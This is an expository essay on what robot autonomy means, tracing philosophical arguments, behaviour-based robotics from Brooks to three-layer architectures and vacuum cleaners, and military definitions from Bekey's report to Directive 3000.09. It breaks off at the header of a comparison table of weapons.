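On stricter notions, a system is not autonomous merely because it produces a pattern that nobody specified. In a simulation by Craig Reynolds, each artificial bird keeps a minimum distance from the others, matches their speed and moves towards the middle of its neighbours. The birds form a flock that divides around obstacles and closes up again. None of the three rules specifies a flock, but the birds cannot change the rules. Wheeler points out that some chemical reactions also organise themselves, and nobody would call them autonomous agents.

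A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat makes a few minor rules for itself, such as the order in which it cleans the rooms. But it cannot change the rule that sends it back to the dock or the rule by which it learns.

### Whose goals?

The philosopher Pim Haselager thinks that roboticists and philosophers cannot easily argue about autonomy because they mean different things by it. Roboticists mean the ability to do a task independently, while philosophers mean the ability to choose one's own goals. Using the philosophers' meaning, one can argue that a robot is not autonomous, however well it manages without help, because an autonomous agent must act on its own goals and a robot's goals come from its programmer.

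Roboticists disagree about whether an autonomous robot's goals must be its own. According to Froese and colleagues, Randall Beer's definition of an autonomous agent allows internal or external goals, whereas Nolfi and Floreano expect autonomous systems to devise their own. Froese and colleagues also warn that much of the field's talk about goals is loose metaphor. Stan Franklin, whom they cite, credits even a thermostat with the single overriding concern of what to do next.

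Learning alone does not answer the argument. A robot built on Pfeifer's value principle learns what to do, but its designer chose what counts as success.

A much better reply is that people do not choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave us hunger, the fear of falling and our attachment to our children, and our upbringing gave us many of our other goals. If a goal cannot be mine because it came from outside me, then hardly any of my goals are mine, and nobody is autonomous.

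Defenders of the argument can answer that evolution has no intentions, while a programmer gives a robot its goals for the programmer's own purposes. This separates robots from the products of natural selection, but it does not address upbringing, because parents also have intentions for their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) offers a more promising answer, describing autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. This definition allows other kinds of outside influence.

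On this view, what people can do with their goals matters more than where they got them. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family farm can think it over, try something else and refuse. Wheeler likewise holds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience, by adding new desires, values and beliefs to those that govern it. The vacuum cleaner cannot consider whether floors are worth cleaning. This version of the argument is preferable because it explains why the machine falls short without also disqualifying people, though it leaves open whether some future machine could meet the standard.

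A difficulty remains, because anyone who revises a goal judges it by other goals, and those also had to come from somewhere. Haselager instead asks what makes a goal belong to the system that has it. He suggests that a system's goals are its own because it has a body and continually tries to keep that body stable.

If somebody reprogrammed the vacuum cleaner to spread dust instead of collecting it, its motors, sensors and battery would work as well as before, because the cleaning mattered only to the owner. But if a person lost their thirst and nobody else made them drink, their body would fail within days. By his standard, the goal that belongs most to the vacuum cleaner is keeping its battery charged, because everything else it does depends on that.

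### What a robot has at stake

Some theorists of living systems go further and claim that only a system that produces and maintains itself has anything at stake. They start from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components keep regenerating the network and separate the system from its surroundings. In a living cell, the usual example, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the substances that the reactions need.

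Froese and colleagues use this theory to separate two kinds of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy concerns how a system deals with its surroundings, such as how stable and flexible its behaviour is, regardless of whether a designer decided what the system is. Constitutive autonomy means that the system makes itself into a distinct thing. They argue that neither concept is enough alone, because tests of behavioural autonomy, such as Pfeifer's, are too easy to pass and tests of constitutive autonomy exclude nearly everything except organisms. They propose keeping both as dimensions for describing a system.

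The case against robot autonomy is that a robot's existence does not depend on what it does. A vacuum cleaner is still a vacuum cleaner after a year switched off, whereas a mouse that stopped all its internal processes for a day would be dead. Steels writes that his robots in the Brussels arena had "a drive to survive", but a robot that ran flat lost nothing, because anyone could recharge and restart it, while a mouse that has starved to death cannot be revived with food.

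Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, has pointed out that people assemble a robot from separately made parts, whereas an animal grows from a single cell and is a working whole at every stage. On this view, a robot with very lifelike behaviour would still lack the kind of body that makes the behaviour matter to it.

The theory counts against machines made of motors and batteries, but it does not show that people could never build a self-producing system. Varela thought that they could, at least in principle. He, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of one in 1974, and since the early 1990s chemists have tried to make simple models of living cells in the laboratory. It is still disputed whether a simulated system can produce itself or only represent one that does.

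Researchers who want to keep working with robots can sensibly reply that self-production is a separate matter. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart hold that self-production and cognition are distinct, so a robot can have cognition without producing itself. Beer takes the agent's existence for granted and treats the conditions that would destroy it as limits on its behaviour. In a model of a Brussels robot, for example, the run would end when the charge reached zero. Researchers can then study how an agent stays within its limits without explaining how it came to have them. The drawback, as Froese and colleagues observe, is that the agent is constitutively autonomous only by definition. Beer concedes that the separation is somewhat artificial, because an animal's behaviour is bound up with how its body maintains itself.

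In *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, Barandiaran (2003) proposes an intermediate notion, behavioural adaptive autonomy, in which a system keeps its essential variables within the limits of viability by adjusting its own interaction with its surroundings. He treats the processes that build and repair the body as a separate level. The Brussels robots come fairly close to this definition. Their essential variable was battery charge, which they maintained by changing how strongly they responded to lamps and boxes. But the limit mattered mainly to the researchers, who had decided to treat an empty battery as death.

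Theorists also disagree on whether constitutive autonomy has degrees. Varela thought that a system either produces itself or does not. Mark Bickhard calls a system autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. The vacuum cleaner has no autonomy in Varela's sense, but it has a little in Bickhard's because it goes back to its dock. Bickhard's version is more useful for comparing machines, but anyone who adopts it can no longer say that only living things have something at stake.

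Emmeche asks whether a robot can have a world of its own. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal experiences it, rather than as a scientist would describe it. The argument that robots can have an Umwelt is that it requires only a loop in which sensing guides action and action changes what is sensed. Walter's tortoises had such a loop, but so does a steam governor, and it seems absurd to think a governor experiences anything.

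Opponents reply that an Umwelt also requires a living subject to experience it. Emmeche admits that this can look like assuming the conclusion, so he adds an argument about evidence. We have good reason to believe that a dog has experiences because it resembles us and because its brain and ours have a common evolutionary origin. A robot does not share that origin, and he thinks it does not resemble us either, since we are not machines. Lifelike behaviour alone therefore does not justify concluding that a robot has experiences.

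The point about ancestry is sound, but it shows only that we lack a reason to believe a robot has an Umwelt, not that we have a reason to deny it. Many of Emmeche's opponents would dispute the claim that we are not machines. Emmeche also considers a bolder idea, that only creatures with experiences can achieve full autonomy, including the graceful movement of higher animals. He grants that this may be impossible to verify. A robot that moved like a cat and was known to experience nothing would refute part of the idea, but nobody knows how to establish that a robot experiences nothing.

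### What engineers and moral philosophers need

An engineer needs a modest notion of autonomy, in which a robot performs certain named functions without an operator and is self-sufficient for a stated time. The vacuum cleaner would have to find its way, avoid the stairs and recharge without help for, say, a month. An engineer can test all of this. Some ability to make rules is also useful, because no designer can foresee every flat, but only within limits that the designer sets. Goals of its own would be a defect in a vacuum cleaner, because the buyer wants a tool for cleaning floors. Harvey (2024) observes that artificial intelligence has overwhelmingly meant tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own.

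A moral philosopher who asks whether a robot governs itself needs the notion of own goals, in the version that requires the robot to be able to examine its goals and revise them for reasons it accepts. A robot can be free from an operator's control without having this ability. Self-maintenance, or Emmeche's question about experience, is more useful for asking whether a robot can be harmed, because a robot can be harmed only if something matters to it. The self-docking vacuum cleaner is autonomous enough for the engineer, but it gives the philosopher no reason to respect its choices or to think that a flat battery harms it.

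Even real self-government would not make a robot blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so it seems that she can do wrong without being to blame.

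## How much outside control was removed in practice

By 1990 behaviour-based robots could walk over obstacles and pick up drink cans without an operator, but they were far from doing the months of useful work that Brooks intended. Many people doubted that he could get that far by adding more behaviours. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, gives detailed reasons for this doubt. Kirsh finished the essay in January 1988, before Brooks's group had published its work on Genghis or Toto.

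### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh understands Brooks to claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, a creature has a concept if it can recognise what different things have in common and use this to think about things it is not sensing. A child with the concept of a dog knows that hitting a dog would hurt it, although the dog's appearance does not show this.

Kirsh grants that people can do a lot without concepts, such as solving a jigsaw puzzle. The player looks for a corner that fits, tries a piece, and learns something even if the attempt fails. A correctly placed piece never spoils a later move, so the player does not have to think ahead. Kirsh calls such activities situation-determined because the surroundings contain enough information to settle each step.

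Making tea for guests is different. Pouring and stirring may need little more than reflexes, but the host first has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits to put out. Loading the tray then depends on how many things are still to come and whether the pile will survive the walk to the parlour. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that go beyond the immediate situation:

- dealing with others whose behaviour one has to predict
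- preparing for events out of range of the senses
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as in following a new recipe
- solving problems, such as making room in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as conversation.

A household robot would also have to balance many wants at once. Kirsh imagines sending one to the refrigerator for a midnight snack. A behaviour-based robot would treat each want as a kind of electrical charge and act on the strongest. The Brussels robots chose between working and recharging in roughly this way. This works well for two or three wants, but someone choosing a meal weighs taste, diet, comfort and appearance against each other, and their order of importance changes with what food is available.

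Subsumption robots also have difficulty with failures. When a higher layer stops working, the robot falls back on a simpler behaviour. Kirsh accepts that this makes it robust in a sense. But when a radio repairman's usual adjustments fail, he works out what could cause the fault and tests his guesses, rather than going back to simpler adjustments. The same failure can need different repairs on different occasions, so a robot that doesn't understand the cause would need a ready-made response for each.

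The designer would have to write all of the robot's responses. Kirsh observes that the designer would use concepts to work them out and then build only the finished responses into the robot. If he is right, a robot without concepts can work without an operator in a complicated household only by depending more heavily on its designer.

### Brooks's answer

Brooks replied to objections of this kind in 1990 and 1991. He complained that whenever he gave a talk, someone would name a task his robots could not do and conclude that the approach was wrong. He argued that nobody objects to a medical diagnosis program because it cannot climb mountains, so builders of robots should also be free to work up to harder tasks. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it is less convincing from Brooks, who also thought his approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence.

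Brooks admitted that nobody could yet say that the approach would scale, but he thought the same was true of its classical rival. He was encouraged by Attila, the successor to Genghis, which had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors, compared with Genghis's 12 motors and about 20 sensors. He was also encouraged by Pattie Maes's method for switching whole groups of behaviours on and off, which made larger collections easier to manage.

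He could also point to Toto, which used its map to predict which landmark came next. This answers Kirsh on one point, since it shows that a behaviour-based robot can have some foresight. But Toto's map represented only places, so the robot could not have used it to work out how many cups to bring.

Kirsh says several times that it is hard to see how a robot could do certain things without concepts, but this does not prove that it could not. He also allows that a machine might have concepts without any internal symbols resembling words. This puts him closer to Brooks than the titles of their papers suggest, because Brooks most wanted to get rid of symbols that a central program manipulates.

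### Where subsumption stalled

Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) reviews what happened after Brooks introduced subsumption. Gat worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had designed a competing architecture, so he is not a neutral judge, but he credits subsumption with a dramatic early success. He writes that while the older robots were still planning, Brooks's were "zipping around the lab like R2D2".

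Gat thinks subsumption peaked with Herbert and that no later subsumption robot had matched it. He calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it retrieving a can flawlessly. But Brooks reported in 1991 that Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times, and did the whole job, including bringing the can back, in one final demonstration. Both accounts can be true if something went wrong during that demonstration. Brooks adds that Herbert's chips worked loose in their sockets after an average of at most 15 minutes. Some of the unreliability therefore came from bad connections rather than subsumption.

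Gat suspects that the architecture itself set a limit, because it lacked a good way to manage complexity. He quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and reported in 1991 that it was not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could force them to redesign the whole controller. Sometimes a lower layer should have overridden a higher one. They also tried letting behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, and mostly found it unhelpful, because two very similar situations could call for different actions.

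This conflicts with Brooks's experience of building Genghis in eight steps without altering any earlier step. The difference may be due to the task, since walking can be divided among legs that do much the same thing, while few tasks in an office are as regular.

Tooth, a robot completed in 1989, also had layers, but its upper layers gave the lower ones advice instead of replacing their results. It measured 30 by 20 centimetres and had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for polystyrene coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. An outdoor robot, Rocky III, did something similar a year later. According to Gat, both ran many dozens of trials without failing, though he concedes that Herbert's task was much harder.

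However, Tooth could do only this one job. To give it another, someone had to rewrite its program, as with Herbert.

### Three layers

Around 1991, at least three groups independently put a planner back on the robot but gave it no direct control of the motors. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, was one of the designers. Brooks had not changed his mind, and in 1991 he denied secretly thinking such a hybrid was necessary and said that only results could settle the question.

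Gat explains the three layers by what each one stores. The bottom layer, the controller, stores almost nothing and connects sensors directly to motors. The middle layer, the sequencer, stores a record of what has happened and uses it to choose which behaviours the controller should run. The top layer, the deliberator, predicts what will happen, as a planner does.

This division exists because stored information can be wrong. Gat describes researchers who had to chase a sense-plan-act robot to press its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn. Storing nothing is also risky. Sound can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle without returning to the sonar, so the sonar misses the wall. A robot with no memory may then drive into a wall that it detected a moment ago.

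Each layer has rules to keep such errors small. The controller must finish each calculation within a short, fixed time, and any data it stores should expire quickly. Its behaviours must also detect their own failures so that the layers above can respond. This is easier than building behaviours that never fail, which Gat considers impossible on a real robot. The sequencer must not search through possible futures, because that would take too long. The deliberator may take as long as it needs while the robot carries on, possibly changing behaviour several times before an answer arrives.

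### Alfred delivers the coffee

Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot about 30 centimetres across with twelve sonars and a laptop on top. It competed in a 1993 mobile robot contest. One person wrote all the code specific to the contest in three days.

Alfred's controller ran a safety routine all the time. The robot stopped if an obstacle was close in front and slowed down at once if one was further away. It sped up again only after a series of clear readings, so a single missed echo did little harm. If an obstacle was on one side, Alfred turned to the other. If it was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a direction, so another routine turned the robot first one way and then the other, by larger and larger angles, until it could move forward. Gat had to design this with some care, because a bad choice of direction can leave a robot turning back and forth forever.

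In the first event, Alfred had to leave a furnished room through a door that could be in any of three places. It had the room's size and its own heading, but not its position. It wandered for a minute and recorded how far it got in each direction, which gave a rough estimate of where it was. It then tried each possible door until it ran out of time for that one. This needed memory but no planning, and Alfred came second.

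The second event took place in a maze. Alfred had a complete map but not its starting position, and it had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. First it drove to the nearest object and followed it for two metres to check that it was a wall. It then continued along the wall, recording each turn, while the deliberator compared the turns with the shapes of the walls on the map. For example, if only one wall in the maze had an inward corner between two outward ones, that series of turns was enough to identify Alfred's location. The deliberator then planned routes to the places where the coffeepot might be. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event.

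However, none of the robot's sensors could detect a coffeepot, so a person had to tell it when it was near one. The organisers had also supplied the map, which Brooks would not have allowed.

Gat concludes that planning is not enough to control a robot, but is not therefore unnecessary. Alfred supports both points. Kirsh was right that a delivery robot needs to take account of things it cannot sense, and Alfred did so with a map and a search. But Gat calls the search trivial by the standards of artificial intelligence, and the layers below it handled everything that had made Shakey slow.

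### Arkin's AuRA

Ronald Arkin had already combined planning with behaviours in his Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), which dates from 1986, the same year as Brooks's paper on subsumption. Its upper part consists of a mission planner that handles the overall goal, a spatial reasoner that uses a map to work out a route, and a sequencer that selects the motor schemas and their gains for each stretch of the route. In a corridor, the sequencer might select separate schemas for moving ahead, staying in the middle and avoiding obstacles.

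AuRA's planner configures the robot for what lies ahead by using the map to choose behaviours, but the behaviours do not use the map as they run. The avoidance schema handles an unexpected chair in the corridor, so the plan remains valid. In Gat's own architecture, by contrast, the sequencer has control and calls the planner for advice when needed.

Arkin thought a robot could both plan and react, and his AuRA architecture combined the two. AuRA also made it much easier to give a robot a new task, since a person could change the goal without rewriting any behaviours. This gave people more control over what the robot did without requiring them to steer it.

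### What the robots still needed from people

| Robot | Help from a person during the run | Support from outside the robot | Preparation of the surroundings | New task without reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | A typed task | A mainframe computer, by radio | Bare, painted rooms | Yes, within its repertoire |
| Herbert | None | None | None | No |
| Tooth | None | None | A light bulb to mark the delivery point | No |
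| Alfred | A message that the coffeepot was near | None | A complete map | A new destination, but not a new kind of job |
| Roomba (2002) | A room size, chosen at the start | Mains electricity for charging | None required | No |

Herbert appears to have received the least help in the first three columns of the table, but it was also the least reliable of the robots that did a complete job. Tooth and Alfred were more dependable partly because people had made their tasks easier.

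Brooks himself moved on to humanoid robots, in a project his group began in 1993 that included the robot Cog. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues write in *Humanoid Robots* that they wanted the robots to act autonomously and safely in ordinary workspaces and to respond to people's natural social cues. In 1986 Brooks had ruled out any human advice, but a robot that responds to social cues is open to a good deal of it, which it has to interpret for itself.

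### The vacuum cleaner and the behaviour tree

The approach had its greatest practical success in robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba, with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis as a student. The early Roomba relied on simple responses like those of the MIT robots. It worked in ordinary homes and did a job that people were willing to pay for. A robot vacuum cleaner that can also return to its dock comes close to Brooks's original aim of long, unattended work.

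It does so because the job tolerates repetition and missed spots. A robot that crosses the same patch of carpet three times does no harm, and one that misses a corner today may reach it tomorrow. Cleaning a floor is thus almost entirely situation-determined in Kirsh's sense. Making tea is not, and a robot wandering at random will not get the right number of cups onto a tray. The home may also need more preparation than the table suggests, since an owner who picks up socks and cables before each run is arranging the surroundings for the robot.

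More complicated controllers also still use behaviours, often arranged in a behaviour tree, a structure roboticists adopted from video games. The program goes through the tree from the top many times a second. The branches end in conditions to check and actions to carry out, each of which reports success, failure or that it is still running. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

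A delivery robot might have a fallback node with two branches. The first sends the robot to the kitchen through the corridor. If a closed door makes that branch fail, the second sends it through the hall. The designer can reuse a branch elsewhere in the tree without rewiring it, which removes much of the difficulty that Hartley and Pipitone had with subsumption. The failure reports serve the same purpose as in Gat's controller. If the hall is blocked too, the robot needs a planner or a person, because a behaviour tree can't generate a new route.

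### Examples, maps and people on call

Many robot builders now train a neural network to control the robot instead of writing its behaviours by hand. The training data often comes from a person who steers the robot through a task while a computer records the sensor readings and motor commands. The network learns to produce similar commands from similar readings. This is a promising answer to Kirsh's worry that a robot built to grasp cans would have to be reprogrammed for cups, because nobody has to find a reliable rule for grasping a cup.

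Training a robot on recorded examples moves the designer's control more than it removes it. Whoever chooses the examples decides which tasks the robot learns and what counts as doing them well. If the person in the recordings always picks up a cup by the handle, the robot will probably do so too. The operator also contributes in a new way, by steering the robot, or one like it, beforehand instead of while it works.

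In May 2025, Brooks published a blog post titled "Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots". *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his remark that large language models produce far better and more human-like language than any earlier chatbot.

Preparation of the surroundings has similarly shifted from altering them to mapping them. Shakey's builders painted the baseboards of a few rooms, whereas a company with driverless cars can leave the streets as they are and give the cars a detailed map. The cars may still be confined to the mapped area. Computers, at least, have become small enough to travel with the robot, as the Shakey team expected.

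The operator is now further away. A driverless taxi can contact an employee in a remote office when it cannot find a way past a blocked lane, much as Alfred depended on somebody to recognise the coffeepot. How much this reduces the taxi's autonomy depends partly on how often it happens. A hypothetical car that needed two minutes of help every four hours would have a person's attention for less than 1 per cent of its journey, and one employee could look after 120 such cars if their calls never overlapped.

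Kinds of remote help also differ in how much control they take from the car. An employee who confirms that a lane is closed gives the car information, and the car still decides how to drive. One who draws a path for it to follow makes part of that decision, and one who steers it from a distance is controlling it directly, even if only for two minutes. A company that reports only the number of calls leaves out these differences. It also leaves out the effect of a failed connection, which may leave a car that normally needs help 1 per cent of the time stuck in the road until somebody fetches it.

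## How the definition passed into military robotics

George Bekey brought his definition of autonomy into military robotics himself. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report he co-wrote for the US Office of Naval Research, repeats the definition with two additions. Behaviour-based robotics had other ties to the armed forces through research funding and iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, but there is no sign that the definition spread through either. The resemblance between some official definitions and Bekey's is poor evidence that he influenced them, because a US government glossary contained several of the same ideas a year before his book came out.

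### Research money

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the defence agency that funded Shakey, also funded the robots that Brooks built to replace machines like it. He first issued *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* as an MIT memo in September 1985, in which he thanks four sponsors. IBM gave him a faculty award, the System Development Foundation gave a grant, and Motorola gave equipment. The Advanced Research Projects Agency contributed through two contracts with the Office of Naval Research, which later paid for the 2008 report.

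This money probably had little influence on what Brooks meant by autonomy. The contract numbers appear to date from 1980 and 1982, before he began to rethink robot control, so the agency was presumably supporting the laboratory in general. It had also paid for Shakey, which took the opposite approach. In the memo, Brooks wanted the robot for a peaceful task, wandering around the laboratory's offices and mapping them.

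Arkin's military work was more closely connected with weapons. According to Lin and colleagues, he was studying questions for the US Army such as whether a robot could follow the laws of war and hold its fire when it recognised a wounded soldier. In the title of his preliminary 2007 report, he calls the robot's architecture a hybrid of deliberative and reactive control, as AuRA was. In this case a military sponsor did pay for a design that included behaviours, for use in armed robots.

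### The PackBot

Besides the Roomba, iRobot made the PackBot, which a soldier can carry in a backpack. It moves on tracks like a small tank and carries cameras, communication equipment and sometimes an arm. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used it to find and detonate improvised bombs and to look inside buildings. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the US had over 5,000 robots of all makes in the two countries, and that these had neutralised 10,000 bombs by 2007.

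A soldier steered the PackBot from a distance while watching its camera feed. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this teleoperation. It uses "remote control" only when the operator has no camera feed and has to watch the vehicle itself, as with a toy car. In both cases the operator controls the robot nearly all the time, so by Bekey's definition the PackBot was much less autonomous than the same company's vacuum cleaner.

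The army could accept steered robots because it mainly wanted to keep soldiers away from bombs, and a steered robot does that as well as an independent one. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study for the US Department of Defense, likewise identifies keeping people away from danger as the main benefit of ground robots.

Autonomy was more useful under water, where radio works badly. Lin and colleagues note that many unmanned submarines had to surface periodically to send and receive messages. A vehicle that stays submerged has to run without an operator for the whole dive.

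### A report for the Navy

In 2008 the philosophers Lin and Abney worked with Bekey at California Polytechnic State University. The three wanted to raise questions of ethics and risk early, without holding up research. They were surprised that the Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems, which looked ahead to 2032, did not contain the word "ethics". Congress had set deadlines of 2010 for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned and 2015 for a third of ground combat vehicles.

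Lin and colleagues surveyed weapons already in service and found none that was fully autonomous in a wide range of situations. SWORDS, a tracked robot with a machine gun, could drive to a target by satellite navigation, but a soldier fired the gun. The Predator aircraft could fly itself to given coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to release its missiles.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on the decks of navy ships, came closest to full autonomy. Its radars and computer search for incoming missiles, track them, identify which are threats, fire, and check whether the target is destroyed. The navy used this automatic mode only as a last line of defence. Samsung had also developed a sentry gun for the border between South and North Korea. A soldier could fire it, or it could fire by itself at anyone its cameras detected, because the South Korean army presumed that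 everyone in the border zone was an enemy.

### What the two additions change

Bekey's original definition fits these weapons poorly. An operator decides when a Predator attacks, so the drone does not run "without any form of external control", and even a Phalanx needs somebody to switch it on. Lin and colleagues keep Bekey's wording but require freedom from control only "once the machine is activated" and "at least in some areas of operation".

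The words about activation mean that the decision to switch a machine on no longer counts as external control. This hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, and Bekey had already called the Roomba autonomous from the moment its owner started it. But a commander may make most of the important decisions about a weapon before switching it on. If an officer sets a sentry gun to automatic mode for one night beside a fence that nobody may cross, the gun counts as autonomous even though the officer has chosen the place, the hours and the kind of target.

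The phrase about areas of operation fixes a problem in Bekey's definition by making autonomy a property of particular functions. The report's examples show that "areas" means activities, not places. The Predator, for instance, has some autonomy because it makes some navigational decisions, even though it makes none about strikes.

As a result, the word "autonomous" now conveys much less. A weapon may be called autonomous because it steers itself, even if a person fires it, or because it fires by itself, even if it cannot move. Nobody can tell from the word alone who decides whom to kill. "At least in some areas" is also a very low standard, which an airliner on autopilot would meet. Lin and colleagues similarly accept that every robot has some autonomy by their definitions, so they use "autonomous robot" for one that has more than usual.

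They also set aside several questions, including free will, personhood, whether machines can think, and moral responsibility, which they distinguish from legal responsibility. This is reasonable in a definition meant only for machines. But they worry about who would be responsible if a robot caused unlawful harm, and autonomy in their sense cannot settle that, because somebody may have been wrong to activate the robot even if nobody controlled it afterwards.

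### Programmers and land mines

In an appendix on autonomy, Lin and colleagues address the problem that no machine is free of control by its designers. They avoid it by not counting the choices of programmers and designers as external control. A robot can then be fully autonomous even if its program determines in advance what it will do in every situation.

The exemption keeps the term usable and agrees with the sensible reading of Bekey's definition, that nobody outside the robot decides what it does while it runs. But it also leaves designer control out of the discussion of weapons, where that control is especially important. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that teams now write programs with millions of lines, that no member knows the whole program, and that its parts may interact in untested ways. A buyer who hears that a weapon is free of external control also needs to know what its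 designers decided in advance and what they overlooked.

Land mines cause more trouble for the definition. A mine fits the wording completely, because it can lie in the ground for years after a soldier arms it, with nobody controlling it. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues discuss a measure by Patrick Hew, of Australia's defence research organisation, that defines a system's autonomy as the time it can run before it must check back with a human. On this measure, a mine has infinite autonomy. They reject the measure for their purposes because they think the ethical problems come from systems that make unforeseen or undesirable choices. They add that, from a legal and ethical standpoint, it seems incoherent to attribute autonomy to an unthinking object such as a mine or a toaster.

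Yet in their survey of weapons they write that mines "may be considered as autonomous" but are not robots, because a robot has to think and a pressure switch does not. But they define thinking partly as having "some degree of autonomy", so the explanation is circular. They also write in the survey that modern torpedoes may count as unmanned underwater vehicles because torpedoes have some autonomy, but the appendix lists them among the things that are not robots.

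The ethical problems also probably don't come only from machines that make choices. A mine kills farmers and children because it cannot choose, and this is a large part of the moral case against mines.

### The robot's software

Lin and colleagues report that by 2008 most robots used a three-level architecture, much like Gat's, with the reflexes of behaviour-based robotics at the bottom and planning at the top. Many developers had recently concentrated on the planning level, which Brooks had tried to do without.

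Some of the research that Lin and colleagues list would reduce designer control. Robots were starting to map their surroundings as they moved, so nobody had to supply a map. Lin and colleagues also think that a military robot has to learn, because no programmer can foresee every situation in a war. They recognise that if designers could predict what a robot would learn, the designers could program it directly and the robot would not need to learn. A weapon that learns may therefore act in ways that neither an operator nor a designer chose. Lin and colleagues expect robots to improve during training missions, which would at least let people observe the results before a battle.

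### NIST's levels

The NIST glossary appeared in September 2004, before Bekey's book. A working group from several federal agencies wrote it, initially for an army modernisation programme called Future Combat Systems. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that its users expect to accomplish a mission assigned by a human, "within a defined scope", without further human intervention.

This roughly anticipates both additions of 2008. What people do before the mission does not make the machine less autonomous, and the machine has to be free of intervention only within limits. Anyone who later wrote a US military definition could have found these ideas in the glossary, or in the ordinary speech of the engineers who compiled it, without reading Bekey.

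The NIST group also wanted to measure autonomy on a scale up to 10. A system's level depends on how complex its mission is, how difficult its surroundings are, and how much it has to interact with people. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone would rank far below one that crosses a battlefield alone, although both run without an operator. Under the glossary's definitions, a team of robots can be fully autonomous while its individual members are not, because they have to coordinate with each other during the mission.

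### The Defense Science Board's boundaries

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, rejected the use of levels of autonomy in 2012. It objected that one vehicle can be at several levels at once. An aircraft may hold its course by itself while one person points its camera and another decides where to send it next, and this division of work may change during landing. The board also thought the levels made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect the people who work with it. It recommended deciding what to delegate to the machine separately for each function and each phase of a mission.

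The board defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. In their 2008 report, Lin and colleagues do not count designers as a source of external control, so that a programmed machine can be free of it. The board takes nearly the opposite approach, emphasising that designers fix how independent an unmanned vehicle is, because the vehicle's actions depend on the information it has, its computing time and the limits of its algorithms.

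The board stressed these limits because it believed that the word "autonomy" made journalists and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action. It thought this fear was delaying useful functions such as automatic return to base, in which an aircraft that loses radio contact flies home by itself. To reassure its readers, the board wrote that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is a weak promise, since a commander can supervise a mission without seeing any particular shot before the weapon fires it.

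### Definitions of an autonomous weapon

Later in 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. If an operator has selected the target and the weapon only has to reach it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but kept the test. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

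The policy is due to change again. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 orders US security agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed only an update, although people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

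The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar test: whether a weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes how such a weapon, once a person activates it, can start an attack based on its sensor readings and a description of targets that somebody has supplied. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

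Like the 2008 definition, these definitions apply after activation and concern particular functions. But they depart from it considerably by leaving out Bekey's extended periods and real-world environment and by considering only the selection and attack of targets. A weapon that steers itself for a whole day is not autonomous under these definitions if a person chooses what it hits, but a fixed gun that runs by itself for ten seconds may be.

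The table applies each definition to four weapons. The Phalanx entry is for its automatic mode. The loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Some models wait for an operator to confirm the target, but the one in the table finds and attacks enemy radars by itself after launch. Lin and colleagues anticipated a similar weapon in 2008, writing that a very small aircraft might itself serve as the weapon on a "suicide" mission.

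| Definition | Land mine | Phalanx gun | Predator | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
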